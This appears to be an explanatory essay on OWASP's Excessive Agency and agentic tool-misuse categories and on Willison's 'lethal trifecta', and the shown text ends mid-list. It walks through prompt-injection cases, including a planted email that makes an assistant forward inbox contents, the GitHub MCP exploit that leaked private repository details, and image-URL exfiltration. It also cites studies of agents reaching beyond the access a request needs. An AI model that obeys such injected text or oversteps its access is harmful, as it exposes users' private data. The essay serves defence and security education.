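# Excessive Agency, Tool Misuse and the Lethal Trifecta in AI Agents

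## What does OWASP mean by Excessive Agency?

Excessive Agency is OWASP's term for a weakness in applications built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when a developer gives the model more functions, wider access rights or more freedom to act than the job requires. A faulty output can then cause the application to delete files, send emails or pay out money. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community that publishes free guidance on writing secure software.

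OWASP is best known for its Top 10 lists. Jeff Williams, one of its founders, wrote the first in 2001 for web developers, most of whom knew little about security. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Steve Wilson says he started the list for language models in the spring of 2023 by giving ChatGPT some entries from the web list and asking for a draft in the same format. A large group of volunteers then took over. According to version 1.1 of the list (OWASP, 2023), they wrote up 43 threats after a month of brainstorming and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. The early lists therefore reflected what specialists worried about rather than a count of attacks. OWASP (2026) tested the latest edition's ranking against thousands of recorded incidents, and Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third.

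### How a model comes to act

A language model produces only text, so it can act only through an application that treats some of that text as requests. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's last invoice. The application sends the model the question and a list of tools, which are functions the application can run, such as a file search. The model outputs a short structured text that names the search tool and the search terms. Ordinary program code reads this text, logs in to the file store, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model can then produce a reply to the user or another tool request. An agent is a system that runs this loop, often many times, with the model's output determining each step. OWASP mostly calls these tools "plugins" in its 2023 documents and "extensions" in its 2025 documents.

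The loop is vulnerable because everything the model reads arrives as one stream of language and, as OWASP explains, models do not separate instructions from data. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can therefore try to give it orders, an attack called prompt injection. The attack is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the model reads it later in a web page, file or email. OWASP's 2023 list offers no foolproof prevention inside the model and recommends limits on the system around it.

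Those limits draw on much older ideas. Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires, so that a fault in one part does little harm. A related idea is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges lets someone with lower privileges misuse them. In the standard example, a compiler may write to a billing file that its users may not touch. A user names that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing data. The compiler had permission to write there but used it for a user who did not. A model that reads an email from a stranger while logged in as its owner is in much the same position.

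### The definition and its three root causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the sixth entry in its 2025 list, defines Excessive Agency as the vulnerability that lets "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Judging by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 edition keeps the definition and causes essentially unchanged.

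The second half of that definition matters most. It applies equally whether a model invents a fact, misreads a badly written prompt or obeys an attacker. If an assistant deletes a folder that its owner wanted to keep, the weakness is that the application let a bad output reach the delete function, whether the model misunderstood the request or followed a hidden instruction in a document. A more reliable model would make such accidents rarer but would not remove the weakness. Excess privilege also appears to matter when nobody is attacking. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how models choose among ready-made skills, found over-privilege under ordinary conditions across model families and subject areas.

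OWASP traces the weakness to one or more of three root causes, which correspond to three points on the path of a tool call.

Excessive functionality means that the model can call functions it doesn't need for its task. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. A tool that the developer tried and abandoned but never disconnected has the same effect. So does an open-ended tool, such as one that is meant to run a single system command but doesn't block others.

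A tool has excessive permissions when its login can do more on the connected system than the tool needs. OWASP gives the example of a tool that only needs to read from a database but connects with an identity that can also insert, update and delete records. In a second example, which is nearly a pure case of the confused deputy, a tool for reading one user's documents logs in with a privileged account that can open every user's.

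Excessive autonomy means that an application takes high-impact actions without an independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The autonomy can be excessive even when deletion is part of the tool's job and its access rights are correct.

Excessive functionality and excessive permissions are easy to confuse because both give an agent too much access, but a tool can have one without the other. If a tool has a delete function but a read-only login, any attempt by the model to delete data will fail with an error. If a tool offers only read functions but its login can also write, it is safe only as long as its code has no flaw. For example, if the tool passes free-form database queries through unchecked, the model can use them to write data.

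### The mailbox assistant, step by step

OWASP illustrates all three causes with one invented case, a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The attack runs as follows.

1. The developer connects the assistant to the user's mailbox through a ready-made tool. Summarising requires only reading, but the tool can also send.
2. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions written for the model.
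3. The assistant fetches the new mail, and the attacker's text enters the model's input alongside the user's request for a summary.
4. The model follows the attacker's text and asks the tool to scan the inbox for sensitive information.
5. The model asks the tool to forward what it found to the attacker's address.
6. The mail service receives the request from a valid login and delivers the message.

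OWASP offers a separate fix for each root cause. One is for the developer to choose a tool that only reads mail. The attack then fails at the fifth step because the tool has no send function. The assistant also loses every feature that needs sending, such as answering a message or forwarding one to a colleague.

Another fix leaves the tool unchanged but restricts the access its login grants. The developer requests read-only rights through OAuth, a standard method by which a user grants an application limited access to an account. The model can still issue a request to send the message, but the mail service rejects it at the sixth step. This protection holds even if the tool's code is faulty, because the model does not control the mail service. It removes the same features as the read-only tool does, and also prevents the agent from filing or deleting messages.

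The last fix keeps the sending function but makes the user review each draft and press "send". This stops the attack between the fifth and sixth steps if the user notices the strange message and address. The assistant can still help with replies, but it cannot work unattended, and someone with forty drafts to approve may stop reading them. OWASP also warns in its 2023 advice on prompt injection that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. An approval screen therefore needs to show the actual message and recipient, not the model's description of them.

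None of the three fixes prevents the injection. The model still reads the attacker's text and may still search the inbox or write a false summary. The fixes also block only one way to send data out. If the assistant has a tool for fetching web addresses, the attacker can try to use that instead.

### Prevention and damage control

The 2025 entry lists eight measures that OWASP says can prevent Excessive Agency. Four of them limit what the model can reach: connecting fewer tools, giving each tool fewer functions, avoiding open-ended tools, and reducing the tools' permissions on other systems. To illustrate the risk of open-ended tools, OWASP describes an application that needs to write its output to a file. A tool that only writes files is much safer for this than one that runs any system command, because the second tool can also do almost anything else.

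A fifth measure is to run each action with the permissions of the user who requested it, instead of through a shared privileged account. A sixth is to require human approval for high-impact actions.

The seventh measure is to have the system that carries out an action, rather than the model, decide whether the action is allowed. OWASP cites the principle of complete mediation, under which every request is checked against the security policy, including requests from trusted components. Version 0.5, an early draft of the list, gives the example of a customer service model that can issue refunds (OWASP, 2023). Its instructions limit a refund to one month's subscription, but a malicious customer talks it into refunding a hundred years of fees. The remedy is to enforce the one-month limit in the refund system itself. The same draft compares this with web development, where programmers never rely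 on checks that run in the visitor's browser, because the visitor can change them. Likewise, anyone who can talk to the model can try to get around a rule that exists only in its instructions.

The eighth measure, cleaning inputs and outputs and testing the code, fits oddly under prevention. Good input checks stop malformed requests from reaching a database, but an English sentence asking the agent to forward an email is not malformed. Human approval prevents harm only to the extent that the human pays attention. Removing a function or a permission is stronger because it works whatever the model or the user does.

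OWASP puts logging and rate limiting in a separate group of measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can reduce the damage. Logs let an operator notice undesirable actions and respond. Rate limits cap how many actions can happen in a given time, which gives the operator longer to notice. A cap on outgoing mail is useful against an assistant that sends spam, because the harm grows with every message, but it does little against the theft in the 2025 example, where a single forwarded email can contain the password or contract the attacker wanted. OWASP recommends rate limiting for that case too, and the entry's history explains why.

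### From the 2023 drafts to LLM06:2025

Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) records that the first draft of the list had related entries on inadequate AI alignment, meaning a model whose objectives and behaviour do not match its intended use, and on insufficient access controls. In the next draft, version 0.5, the working group kept and improved half of the original entries and replaced the rest, according to OWASP (2023). Excessive Agency appears there as LLM08, in a single paragraph that treats invented facts, injections and clumsy prompts alike but does not name any root causes. Version 0.9 adds the root causes, and in it OWASP (2023) also points out that a model has no inherent agency and acts only because applications use its output as a trigger. The final 2023 text, *LLM08*, is close to the 2025 version but not identical.

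| Version | Model behaviour covered | Root causes | Human approval for | What the mailbox attack does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (2023) | "any undesirable operation" | None named | All actions | Sends spam |
| 0.9 (2023) | Unexpected outputs | Three | All actions | Sends spam |
| Final LLM08 (2023) | Unexpected or ambiguous outputs | Three | All actions | Sends spam |
| LLM06:2025 | Unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs | Three | High-impact actions | Searches the inbox and forwards the findings |

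The advice on rate limiting dates from the spam version and stayed in place when the attack changed.

The word "manipulated" adds less than it seems to, since every earlier version already listed prompt injection as a possible trigger. The 2025 version adds two sources of injection besides a malicious user: an earlier call to a compromised tool and, in multi-agent systems, a compromised peer agent. Each step an agent takes uses the results of previous steps, so one poisoned result can steer all the later ones. An agent that takes messages from another agent is also exposed to whatever that agent has read. OWASP (2024) said it expanded the entry because of the growing use of agents that act with less direct human oversight. Yet the new approval rule asks for less human involvement than the 2023 text did, presumably because an agent that needs permission for every step has little autonomy.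 The rule relies on the term "high-impact", which OWASP does not define.

Version 0.5 also had separate entries on permissions and on plugins. LLM06 Permission Issues concerned applications that lose track of who authorised what when one tool's output leads to another tool's use. LLM10 Insecure Plugins concerned tools that accept free-form text instead of only specific values. The documents show that Permission Issues became part of a new entry, LLM07 Insecure Plugin Design, rather than the "excessive permissions" part of Excessive Agency. In the introduction to version 0.9, OWASP reports merging two earlier entries but doesn't name them. All three examples from Permission Issues appear almost word for word in the new entry, next to examples from Insecure Plugins. Excessive Agency developed alongside that entry and shared some of its concerns.

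The 2025 list has no entry for plugins. One piece of the old plugin advice survives in LLM06:2025 as the eighth measure, on input cleaning and code testing. The eight measures omit the advice on combinations of tools, so they mostly address each tool separately. The 2023 drafts had told developers not to call a sensitive tool after any other tool. They had also recommended taint tracing, which means tracking which tools have contributed text to the model's input and giving the next tool call no more authority than the least authorised of them had. Applied to single functions, the rule against calling a sensitive tool after another would have stopped the mailbox attack even with sending enabled, because the assistant had already read a stranger's mail. It would also have blocked every legitimate task that involves reading before acting, which covers most of what people want from agents.

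### Excessive compared with what?

The definition's main weakness is the word "excessive", which compares what the model has with what the task needs. OWASP offers no way to measure either. The mailbox example avoids this problem by fixing the task in advance. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need to send it. If the assistant must also answer routine messages, the same tool and login are no longer excessive in function or permission, but the attack still works. The only remaining objection is to the assistant's autonomy, which depends on whether a routine email counts as high-impact. Harm done through a tool that the task needs is part of what OWASP later listed separately as tool misuse.

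Least privilege has always had this problem, and engineers have found it useful anyway. A reviewer does not need to measure agency to see that something is wrong when a summarising tool can send mail. It is easier to judge which permissions a narrow application needs, and this becomes harder as the assistant becomes more general.

Researchers have since begun to measure something close to excess, which is how often agents choose a more privileged tool than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents simulated tasks with a small set of interchangeable tools, each of which could finish the job alone. The experimenters knew which weaker tools were enough, so they could count how often an agent chose a stronger one. This was common across a wide range of mainstream models. A later experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*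 (2026), ran eight models through 544 such scenarios. Labelling each tool with its privilege level cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. Both results depend on knowing in advance which tools suffice, and few developers of real applications have that information.

These experiments also don't quite measure Excessive Agency as OWASP defines it, because they record which tools a model chooses rather than what the developer has made available to it. An application with a delete function that the model never uses gets a perfect score on such a test but still has the weakness.

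*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in eight areas involving private data and counted access as unauthorised when it went beyond what the user's request explicitly required. All seven models significantly overstepped. The strongest predictor of how far they went was how specific the request was, ahead of the number of tools available, while the randomness setting of the model's output had little effect. What counts as "excessive" therefore depends on the user's wording. A request for the date of a dentist appointment sets a clear limit on access, unlike a request for help getting organised. A developer could grant access separately for each request instead of once for the whole application, but the system would still need a way to determine what each request requires, which is hard when the request is vague.

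## Why did OWASP make tool misuse a separate threat for agents?

An agent can do serious damage with a tool that its task requires, so removing excessive agency does not prevent this. OWASP calls the problem tool misuse and has listed it separately since February 2025, when it first issued a catalogue of threats to agents. The current version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), has 17 entries and defines tool misuse (T2) as attackers using deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while it stays within its authorised permissions.

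OWASP describes tool misuse as "partially covered by LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency". Tool misuse goes beyond that entry because agents connect to tools dynamically, keep memory, delegate work to other agents and chain tool calls.

### What agents add to the problem

The mailbox assistant had a fixed set of tools that a reviewer could check before launch. Many newer agents add tools while running, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools from different suppliers. A review done before launch goes out of date whenever a supplier adds or changes a tool.

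Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel assistant until its memory records chartered flights as free. The attacker can then book flights without paying. The booking request may contain nothing suspicious, because the manipulation happened earlier.

When agents delegate tasks to each other, an instruction written by a stranger can arrive from a trusted agent, which hides its origin. LLM06:2025 already covered compromised peer agents, so delegation is a weaker reason than memory for making tool misuse a separate threat.

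Chains of tool calls are hard to police because each step can look legitimate, so restrictions on individual tools may not help. For example, an agent could fetch sensitive data through one tool and put it in a reply that the wrong person can read.

### Five hundred seats

Harm can also come from a single call with one bad value. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one, and the company loses money. OWASP gives no further detail, but suppose the agent has a reservation function that takes an event, a date and a number of seats. The attacker words a request so that the model fills in 500. The application allows the call because the agent has permission to use the function, and a format check passes because 500 is a whole number.

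The agent needs the reservation function and a login that can write bookings, so disconnecting tools or cutting permissions doesn't help here. Limiting the number of seats does. The booking system could refuse any order above ten seats unless a member of staff approves it. It would also have to count seats across orders, or the attacker could place fifty orders for ten. However, a school that wants sixty seats would then have to wait for approval.

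Whether such a cap counts as least privilege depends on how narrowly one defines a privilege. If the privilege is "may make reservations", the agent had exactly what it needed, but if it is "may reserve up to ten seats per customer", the agent had too much. OWASP defined privilege narrowly in its 2023 refund example, so the remedy for this kind of tool misuse predates T2.

### Three permitted calls

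In OWASP's example of chaining, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract the records of high-value customers and send them out through an automated email system. If the agent does this by reading a database, exporting the results to a file and emailing the file, an ordinary permission check tests each call separately.

| Call | What the check establishes | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
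| Read customer records | The agent may read the customer database | Whether the current task needs these records |
| Export them to a file | The agent may create files | Where the file will go |
| Email the file | The agent may write to people outside the company | Whose records are in the attachment |

All three calls pass, and the records leave the company.

Only some least-privilege limits would have stopped this attack. A read-only database login would not have helped, because the attack never changes the database. Removing the email tool would have stopped it, but a customer service agent has to write to customers, most of whom have outside addresses. A narrower rule would let the agent write only to the address on file for the customer whose case is open. Limiting the database tool to that customer's records would be stronger still, because even an attacker who is a genuine customer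 would then receive nobody else's data.

LLM06:2025 recommends running each action with the permissions of the user who requested it. That works if the attacker is a customer typing into a chat window, because the database will return only that customer's records. It fails if the attacker hides instructions in a document that a sales manager asks the agent to read, because the agent then acts with the manager's rights, which may cover every record. Stopping the theft would require a control based on the whole sequence of actions, such as blocking email to outside addresses once the agent has read records in bulk. Such a control is close to the taint tracing in OWASP's 2023 drafts.

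### From T2 to ASI02

In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). Its second entry is ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, three leaders of the work, explain that the project had already discussed excessive agency but "felt that we have to go deeper".

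ASI02 is broader than T2. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues write in *OWASP ASI02* that it covers agents that stay within their authorised privileges but misuse legitimate tools because of prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or ambiguous instructions. Of these causes, only prompt injection requires an attacker. OWASP's earlier catalogue mostly put harm without an attacker under T7, the threat for misaligned and deceptive behaviour.

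Ambiguous instructions are therefore explicitly part of ASI02. The entry applies if a user asks an agent to clear out old files and it deletes some the user still needs. It is less clear whether the entry covers plain error. While OWASP was drafting it, a reviewer asked for an example in which an agent picks up a figure that is wrong but not malicious and enters it as income in an accounting spreadsheet. None of the seven attack patterns that Bhavsar and colleagues list for ASI02 matches that case. The definition could still cover it, because it includes legitimate tools applied in an "unsafe or unintended way". Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* goes further and names flawed planning as a cause.

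Most of the examples nonetheless involve attackers. In the January 2026 slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) explains ASI02 as attackers using ambiguous or injected content to influence which tool an agent chooses or what values it fills in. Bhavsar and colleagues do describe one accident, in which a Taco Bell ordering agent ordered 18,000 glasses of water in one session. They attribute it to loop amplification, in which an agent repeats tool calls without limit. Whatever the cause, the case resembles the 500-seat example but has no attacker, and a limit on orders would have caught both.

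### Least agency

With the agentic list, OWASP also introduced a principle called least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits what it can decide alone. For example, suppose two agents have the same email tool and login. One chooses its own recipients and what to send. The other has less agency because it can reply only to the customer whose case is open and needs a person's approval to attach a file.

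Bhavsar and colleagues at Galileo, which sells controls for agents, apply the principle of least agency to software subscriptions. In their example, a customer's administrator tells a provisioning agent that the contract has just been renewed and asks for the top plan with 500 extra seats. The agent confirms that the account exists and grants everything, although the customer never bought that plan. Under least agency, the agent could look up subscriptions and make upgrades from a pre-approved list. A larger change would need a confirmation token from the billing system, which the agent cannot generate, so the customer's claim about the contract would not be enough.

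This is close to OWASP's earlier advice on excessive autonomy, one of the three root causes of Excessive Agency. The advice for ASI02 extends it from single high-impact actions to an agent's behaviour over time. It includes budgets that slow or stop an agent once its tool calls reach a set number or cost, and credentials that expire as soon as the agent has used them.

### Where ASI02 meets its neighbours

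ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, concerns attacks that change what an agent is trying to do. Goal hijack and tool misuse can occur separately. A hijacked agent that writes a misleading summary may not have misused any tool, and an agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files is still pursuing its user's goal. Most attacks involve both, and the examples Sotiropoulos gives for the two entries would each fit either one. In the goal hijack example, a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send earlier messages outside the company. In the tool misuse example, a crafted input makes an agent treat valid records as old, delete them and send the affected data out.

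ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, covers agents acting with authority they should not have. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant's powerful login token leaks to a less privileged agent, and an attacker uses that agent to make a private code repository public. A test for telling this apart from tool misuse came out of the discussion of ASI02's first draft, which Gaurav M and Goodman submitted to OWASP's GitHub repository as pull request 730, *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*. An agent that pretends to be someone else creates an identity problem, while an agent that only persuades another to do something the other is already allowed to do causes tool misuse. If an attack involves both, identity is the primary cause when the impersonation made the misuse possible.

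The published list does not seem to follow this test. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes one pattern of identity abuse in which a low-privilege agent relays valid-looking instructions to a more privileged one. That involves no impersonation, so under the test it would be tool misuse.

ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, covers tools and other components that are malicious or compromised. The draft of ASI02 assigned all poisoned and impersonated tools to ASI04 and covered only legitimate tools that an agent uses unsafely. But Bhavsar and colleagues include tampered tool descriptions and malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones among the attack patterns for the published ASI02. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because a tampered description of one tool can lead an agent to misuse another tool that has not been compromised.

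Incidents often fit more than one of OWASP's ten agentic codes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) applies the codes to recorded incidents, and the 451 incidents within their scope have an average of 2.14 codes each. The codes evidently work better as descriptions of the parts of an incident than as mutually exclusive categories.

### A classic permissions problem?

The first example in the draft of ASI02 was an email summariser that could also delete or send messages without the user's confirmation, nearly the same mailbox assistant that OWASP uses to illustrate Excessive Agency. A reviewer asked whether it was "more a classic permissions problem" than one unique to agents. The reply was that it is "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", but that the outcome also depends on how developers design the system and how the model uses its permissions when an agent coordinates many tools. Over-privileged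 access came first in the draft because it was among the biggest issues in tool misuse.

The reviewer also objected to one of the draft's examples of tool misuse, a chain of a database read, a file export and an email to an outside address. The reviewer said it belonged under ASI03, and the reply agreed to remove it, which is odd because no agent in the chain borrows an identity or exceeds a permission. The reviewer assigned the advice on least privilege to ASI03 too, but the reply favoured keeping it. Judging by the patterns Bhavsar and colleagues list, the published entry still includes both over-privileged access and the forwarding of internal query results to an outside address.

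The view that tool misuse is an old problem has good support. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for running an operation with more privilege than it needs. The idea of abusing a legitimate function is also older than AI agents. CIRCL's *Functionality Misuse* reproduces a general attack pattern in which an adversary uses an application's legitimate capability for harm without altering it. The security company Adversa AI argues that most tool misuse happens because agents have more power than they need.

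One of Bhavsar and colleagues' own scenarios also supports this. An attacker posing as a new relationship manager at a bank gets an agent to write the holdings of all the bank's richest clients to a shared table. They classify the scenario as tool misuse, but their first remedy is to limit each manager's queries to that manager's own clients, which is ordinary least privilege.

The main argument for a separate category is that tool misuse needs different remedies. Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* says the agentic list splits Excessive Agency into goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agents, each of which needs different enforcement. According to a guide by jinnu92, developers fix Excessive Agency by reducing what an agent can do, and tool misuse by constraining the values and sequences it uses. This distinction leaves out over-privileged tools, which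 OWASP also includes in its tool misuse category, ASI02. However, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) questions the list's practical benefit, saying that it shows the risks of autonomy, delegation and tool integration but gives too little detail about attacks and is hard to translate into controls.

According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), OWASP also made the split because its earlier guidance assumed a single run of the model. This is only partly right, since LLM06:2025 already covered agents that work in many steps.

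The argument from remedies holds for part of ASI02. An email summariser that can send mail has Excessive Agency, and a second label adds little. But with the 500 seats and the three permitted calls, a reviewer may find no tool or broad permission to remove, so the developer has to limit quantities, recipients and sequences instead. Conventional software needs such limits too, but its programmers choose the order of the steps and can test it in advance. An agent can combine the same functions in an order that nobody considered. ASI02 is therefore mostly Excessive Agency applied to longer chains of action, and it deserves separate attention because reviewers checking tools and permissions before launch cannot anticipate every chain.

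### Component or actor

The security company Invicti reports that the Excessive Agency entry in OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications now refers readers to the separate agentic list when the model is an actor and not just a component. A component produces output for an application whose code determines what happens next, while an actor calls tools, carries memory between sessions and affects other systems.

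This line is especially hard to draw for Excessive Agency, because a model that cannot trigger any action cannot have excessive agency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats any assistant with a tool as an agent and places the control for both on the tool call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses more specific criteria, distinguishing agents from chatbots by their delegated authority, stored state and contact with untrusted material. The mailbox assistant can send mail for its owner and reads messages from strangers, but it may remember nothing between sessions. By these criteria it is largely an agent, but OWASP uses it to explain a risk in the list for components, so its developer would need both lists.

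## What does the lethal trifecta add?

The lethal trifecta is a test for one kind of harm, the theft of private data. It comes from Simon Willison, an open-source developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns users against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Unlike OWASP's definition of Excessive Agency, this test does not depend on what the agent's task requires.

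### From reading to theft

The argument starts from prompt injection. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an order to fetch the user's private data and email it to an attacker. In June 2025 he thought there was a very good chance that the model would obey. A warning in the developer's prompt makes this less likely, but an attacker can phrase the order in endless ways.

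If an attacker can sometimes take control of the model, the damage depends on what the rest of the agent can do. Without access to untrusted content, the agent gives the attacker no way to send the model instructions. Without access to private data, it has nothing worth sending. Without an outward channel, it may collect the data, but the attacker never receives it. Removing any one of these three capabilities therefore prevents the data theft, even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads.

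Outward channels are easy to overlook. For example, an agent can display an image whose web address contains the stolen text. When the user's browser requests the image, the attacker's server records the address. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outward channel, and even a link that the user might click. He still considers outward communication generally the easiest capability to remove without making an agent much less useful.

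Untrusted content is harder to keep out because it can be stored in places that look internal. In 2025, Noma Security reported an attack on Salesforce's agent in which the malicious text arrived through a web form for sales enquiries and took effect when an employee asked the agent about the enquiry.

### The GitHub exploit

Three weeks before Willison's essay, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) how one widely used set of tools could supply all three capabilities. The report describes an attack on agents that use the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

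GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. A pull request proposes a change to a repository's files, and anyone can read the pull requests on a public repository. The MCP server lets an agent read issues, open files and create pull requests for its user.

The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up an account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories. They then filed an issue on the game that read like a friendly suggestion. In it, they wrote that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for a new section about the author, based on the introductory files of all the author's repositories. They added that the author did not care about privacy. Then, acting as the user, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues.

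| Step | What moves | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's instructions | Public issue | The model's input |
| 2 | Personal and project details | Private repositories | The model's input |
| 3 | The same details | The model's output | Public pull request |

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the attack used no bug in the server. The agent could reach the private repositories because the server works through the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone with a patch.

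The company proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model would block any tool call to a repository other than the first one used in that session. After reading the public issue, the agent would be unable to open the private repositories. The rule would also block some legitimate work, such as updating an application to match a change in a library stored in another repository.

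DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes another proposal, an optional filter that shows the agent only text from people who can change the repository's code. The filter removes most untrusted content, but it also removes bug reports from outsiders, which public issue lists exist to collect.

In August 2025, GitHub announced a partial defence that scans tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as login credentials (GitHub, 2025). This blocks a common and expensive leak, but a scanner of this kind would probably have missed the salary in the demonstration because it is not a credential.

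### Why MCP moves the risk to users

Willison lists 14 commercial products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which he had seen this type of data theft between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws, usually by closing the outward channel. They could do this because each controlled its whole product.

MCP changes that because a user might install an email tool from one supplier and a web browsing tool from another. The email tool gives the agent access to private data, while the browsing tool exposes it to strangers' text and lets it send web requests. Each supplier can check its own tool, but neither knows what the user will connect alongside it. Willison concluded that vendors could do nothing to protect people who mix tools in this way, and that users had to avoid the combination themselves. He later raised the same concern about the workplace application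 Notion, which leaves the choice of MCP connections to users who are unlikely to understand the threat.

His conclusion is too strong for the company that supplies the application running the agent. Leaving the decision to users is partly that company's design choice, because it can see every connected tool and could refuse a dangerous combination or require approval for it.

### A support agent and a database agent

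A support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and replies by email needs a tool for each of these tasks. If its login can only read accounts and its replies are routine, a reviewer checking for excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy would find nothing obviously wrong. Yet anyone can write to the agent, the accounts are private and the replies leave the company. An attacker could ask about a late parcel and add instructions to include another customer's home address in the reply.

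Allowing the agent to reply only to the person who wrote in does not help here, because that person is the attacker. The agent also cannot stop reading strangers' messages, because that is its job. The remaining option is to have the lookup tool return only the account of the customer who is writing, as confirmed by a login. That limit would also have stopped the theft through three permitted calls.

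Under a narrow definition of privilege, the support agent's access to every account was already excessive. But the tool looks reasonable to a reviewer who asks whether a support agent needs to look up accounts. The trifecta gives the reviewer a reason to ask whose data could reach whom.

Checking for the trifecta can also reveal outward channels that do not look like communication. In July 2025 Willison discussed an attack that the security company General Analysis demonstrated on the MCP server of Supabase, a database service. A malicious support ticket contained instructions for a developer's coding assistant to read a table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could read the ticket, so the assistant did not need an email tool to leak the tokens. Read-only access to the database, which Supabase recommended, would have closed this channel.

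An agent can also have excessive agency without the full trifecta. For example, a maintenance agent might read only instructions from its company's engineers and be unable to send anything outside the company, but be able to delete the main database without confirmation. One misunderstood instruction could then destroy the company's records. The agent has excessive functionality and permissions if maintenance never involves deleting the database, and excessive autonomy if it sometimes does, because nobody has to confirm the deletion.

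| Agent | Excessive Agency? | Lethal trifecta? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser that can also send | Yes | Yes |
| Support agent with three necessary tools | Not obviously | Yes |
| Maintenance agent that can delete a database | Yes | No |

In August 2026 Willison similarly distinguished agents that cause damage by accident, for example by clearing a production database, from agents that are manipulated through prompt injection. He said prompt injection worried him more.

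The trifecta is quicker to apply than OWASP's test because a reviewer only has to check for three capabilities. However, it doesn't measure the extent of each capability. For example, an agent that can read a lunch calendar and one that can read medical records both count as having access to private data.

### The argument over filters

Many companies sell filters, or "guardrails", that try to detect malicious instructions before an agent acts on them. Willison is suspicious of claims that these products catch 95% of attacks, and he calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web application security. Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 14 attempts will probably succeed at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and with 100 attempts the chance is over 99%. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a blocked message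 may never work, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than these figures suggest.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences using attacks that adapt to the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) reproduces the results for each defence. PIGuard, a filter, had the best result of the 12, but it still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks after stopping every attack in a fixed test set. A vendor's claim to stop 95% of attacks is therefore weak evidence if it comes from testing against a list of known attacks.

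In September 2025, The Economist argued for partial defences by comparing AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built in redundancy because they could not trust the quality of their iron. If three independent filters each miss 5% of attacks, for example, only one attack in 8,000 gets past all three. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, mostly accepts the comparison for building software on language models but rejects it for security, because an adversary will look for the attack that gets through. Filters built on similar models may also miss the same attacks, in which case far more than one in 8,000 would get through.

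Layered defences lower the risk from an attacker who sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies and never learns what stopped it. They protect a company much less against a patient attacker who has singled it out. Willison himself recommends partial measures, such as giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. This reduces the loss from a theft without relying on a model to recognise the attack.

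### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta accepts that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and its advice to developers follows from that. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
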